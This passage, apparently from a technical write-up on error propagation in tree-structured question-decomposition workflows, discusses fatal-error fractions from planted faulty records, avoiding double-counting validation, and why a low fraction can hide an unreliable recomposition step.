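| 3 | 83% | 34.5% | 58% |
| 5 | 77% | 31% | 60% |

The last column is a rough fatal-error fraction, with the ordinary runs as the baseline. Later retries replaced the planted record in about 78% of cases, but most final answers were still wrong. Some replacements were wrong too, and some workers had already used the planted record. In a tree, correcting a subanswer should therefore trigger a rerun of everything that used it.

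Multiplying these fractions by the natural error rates from the same study would count the benefit of validation twice and make the workflow look safer than it is. Santos planted the records before validation, so the fractions already include any corrections that validation prompted, and the natural error rates count only the errors left after validation. An experimenter should measure e and f at the same point, either before or after validation.

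### When a low fraction is bad news

A low fatal-error fraction reduces the estimated failure rate only if the root's recomposition is reliable. For example, two trees could each have 39 nodes below the root, with e = 2% and f = 0.1 at every one. In the first, recomposition catches most wrong subanswers and introduces its own error 2% of the time. In the second, it mostly ignores the subanswers and answers from memory, and is wrong 30% of the time. The root answer would be wrong in 9% of runs of the first tree and 35% of runs of the second.

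The two trees have the same fractions but need different changes. Making the second tree's leaves more accurate would do little, and checking them would waste money, because recomposition barely uses them. That tree needs a recomposition step that relies on the subanswers. This would raise f, but the root answer will be right more often if the subanswers are better than the model's memory.

Answering the root question without any subanswers helps tell the two cases apart. If accuracy is about the same as with the full tree, the tree is probably adding little. Another test is to replace wrong subanswers with right ones. Even a low fatal-error fraction that comes from correction may depend on what the model already knows, so it needs measuring again on the questions the tree will face.
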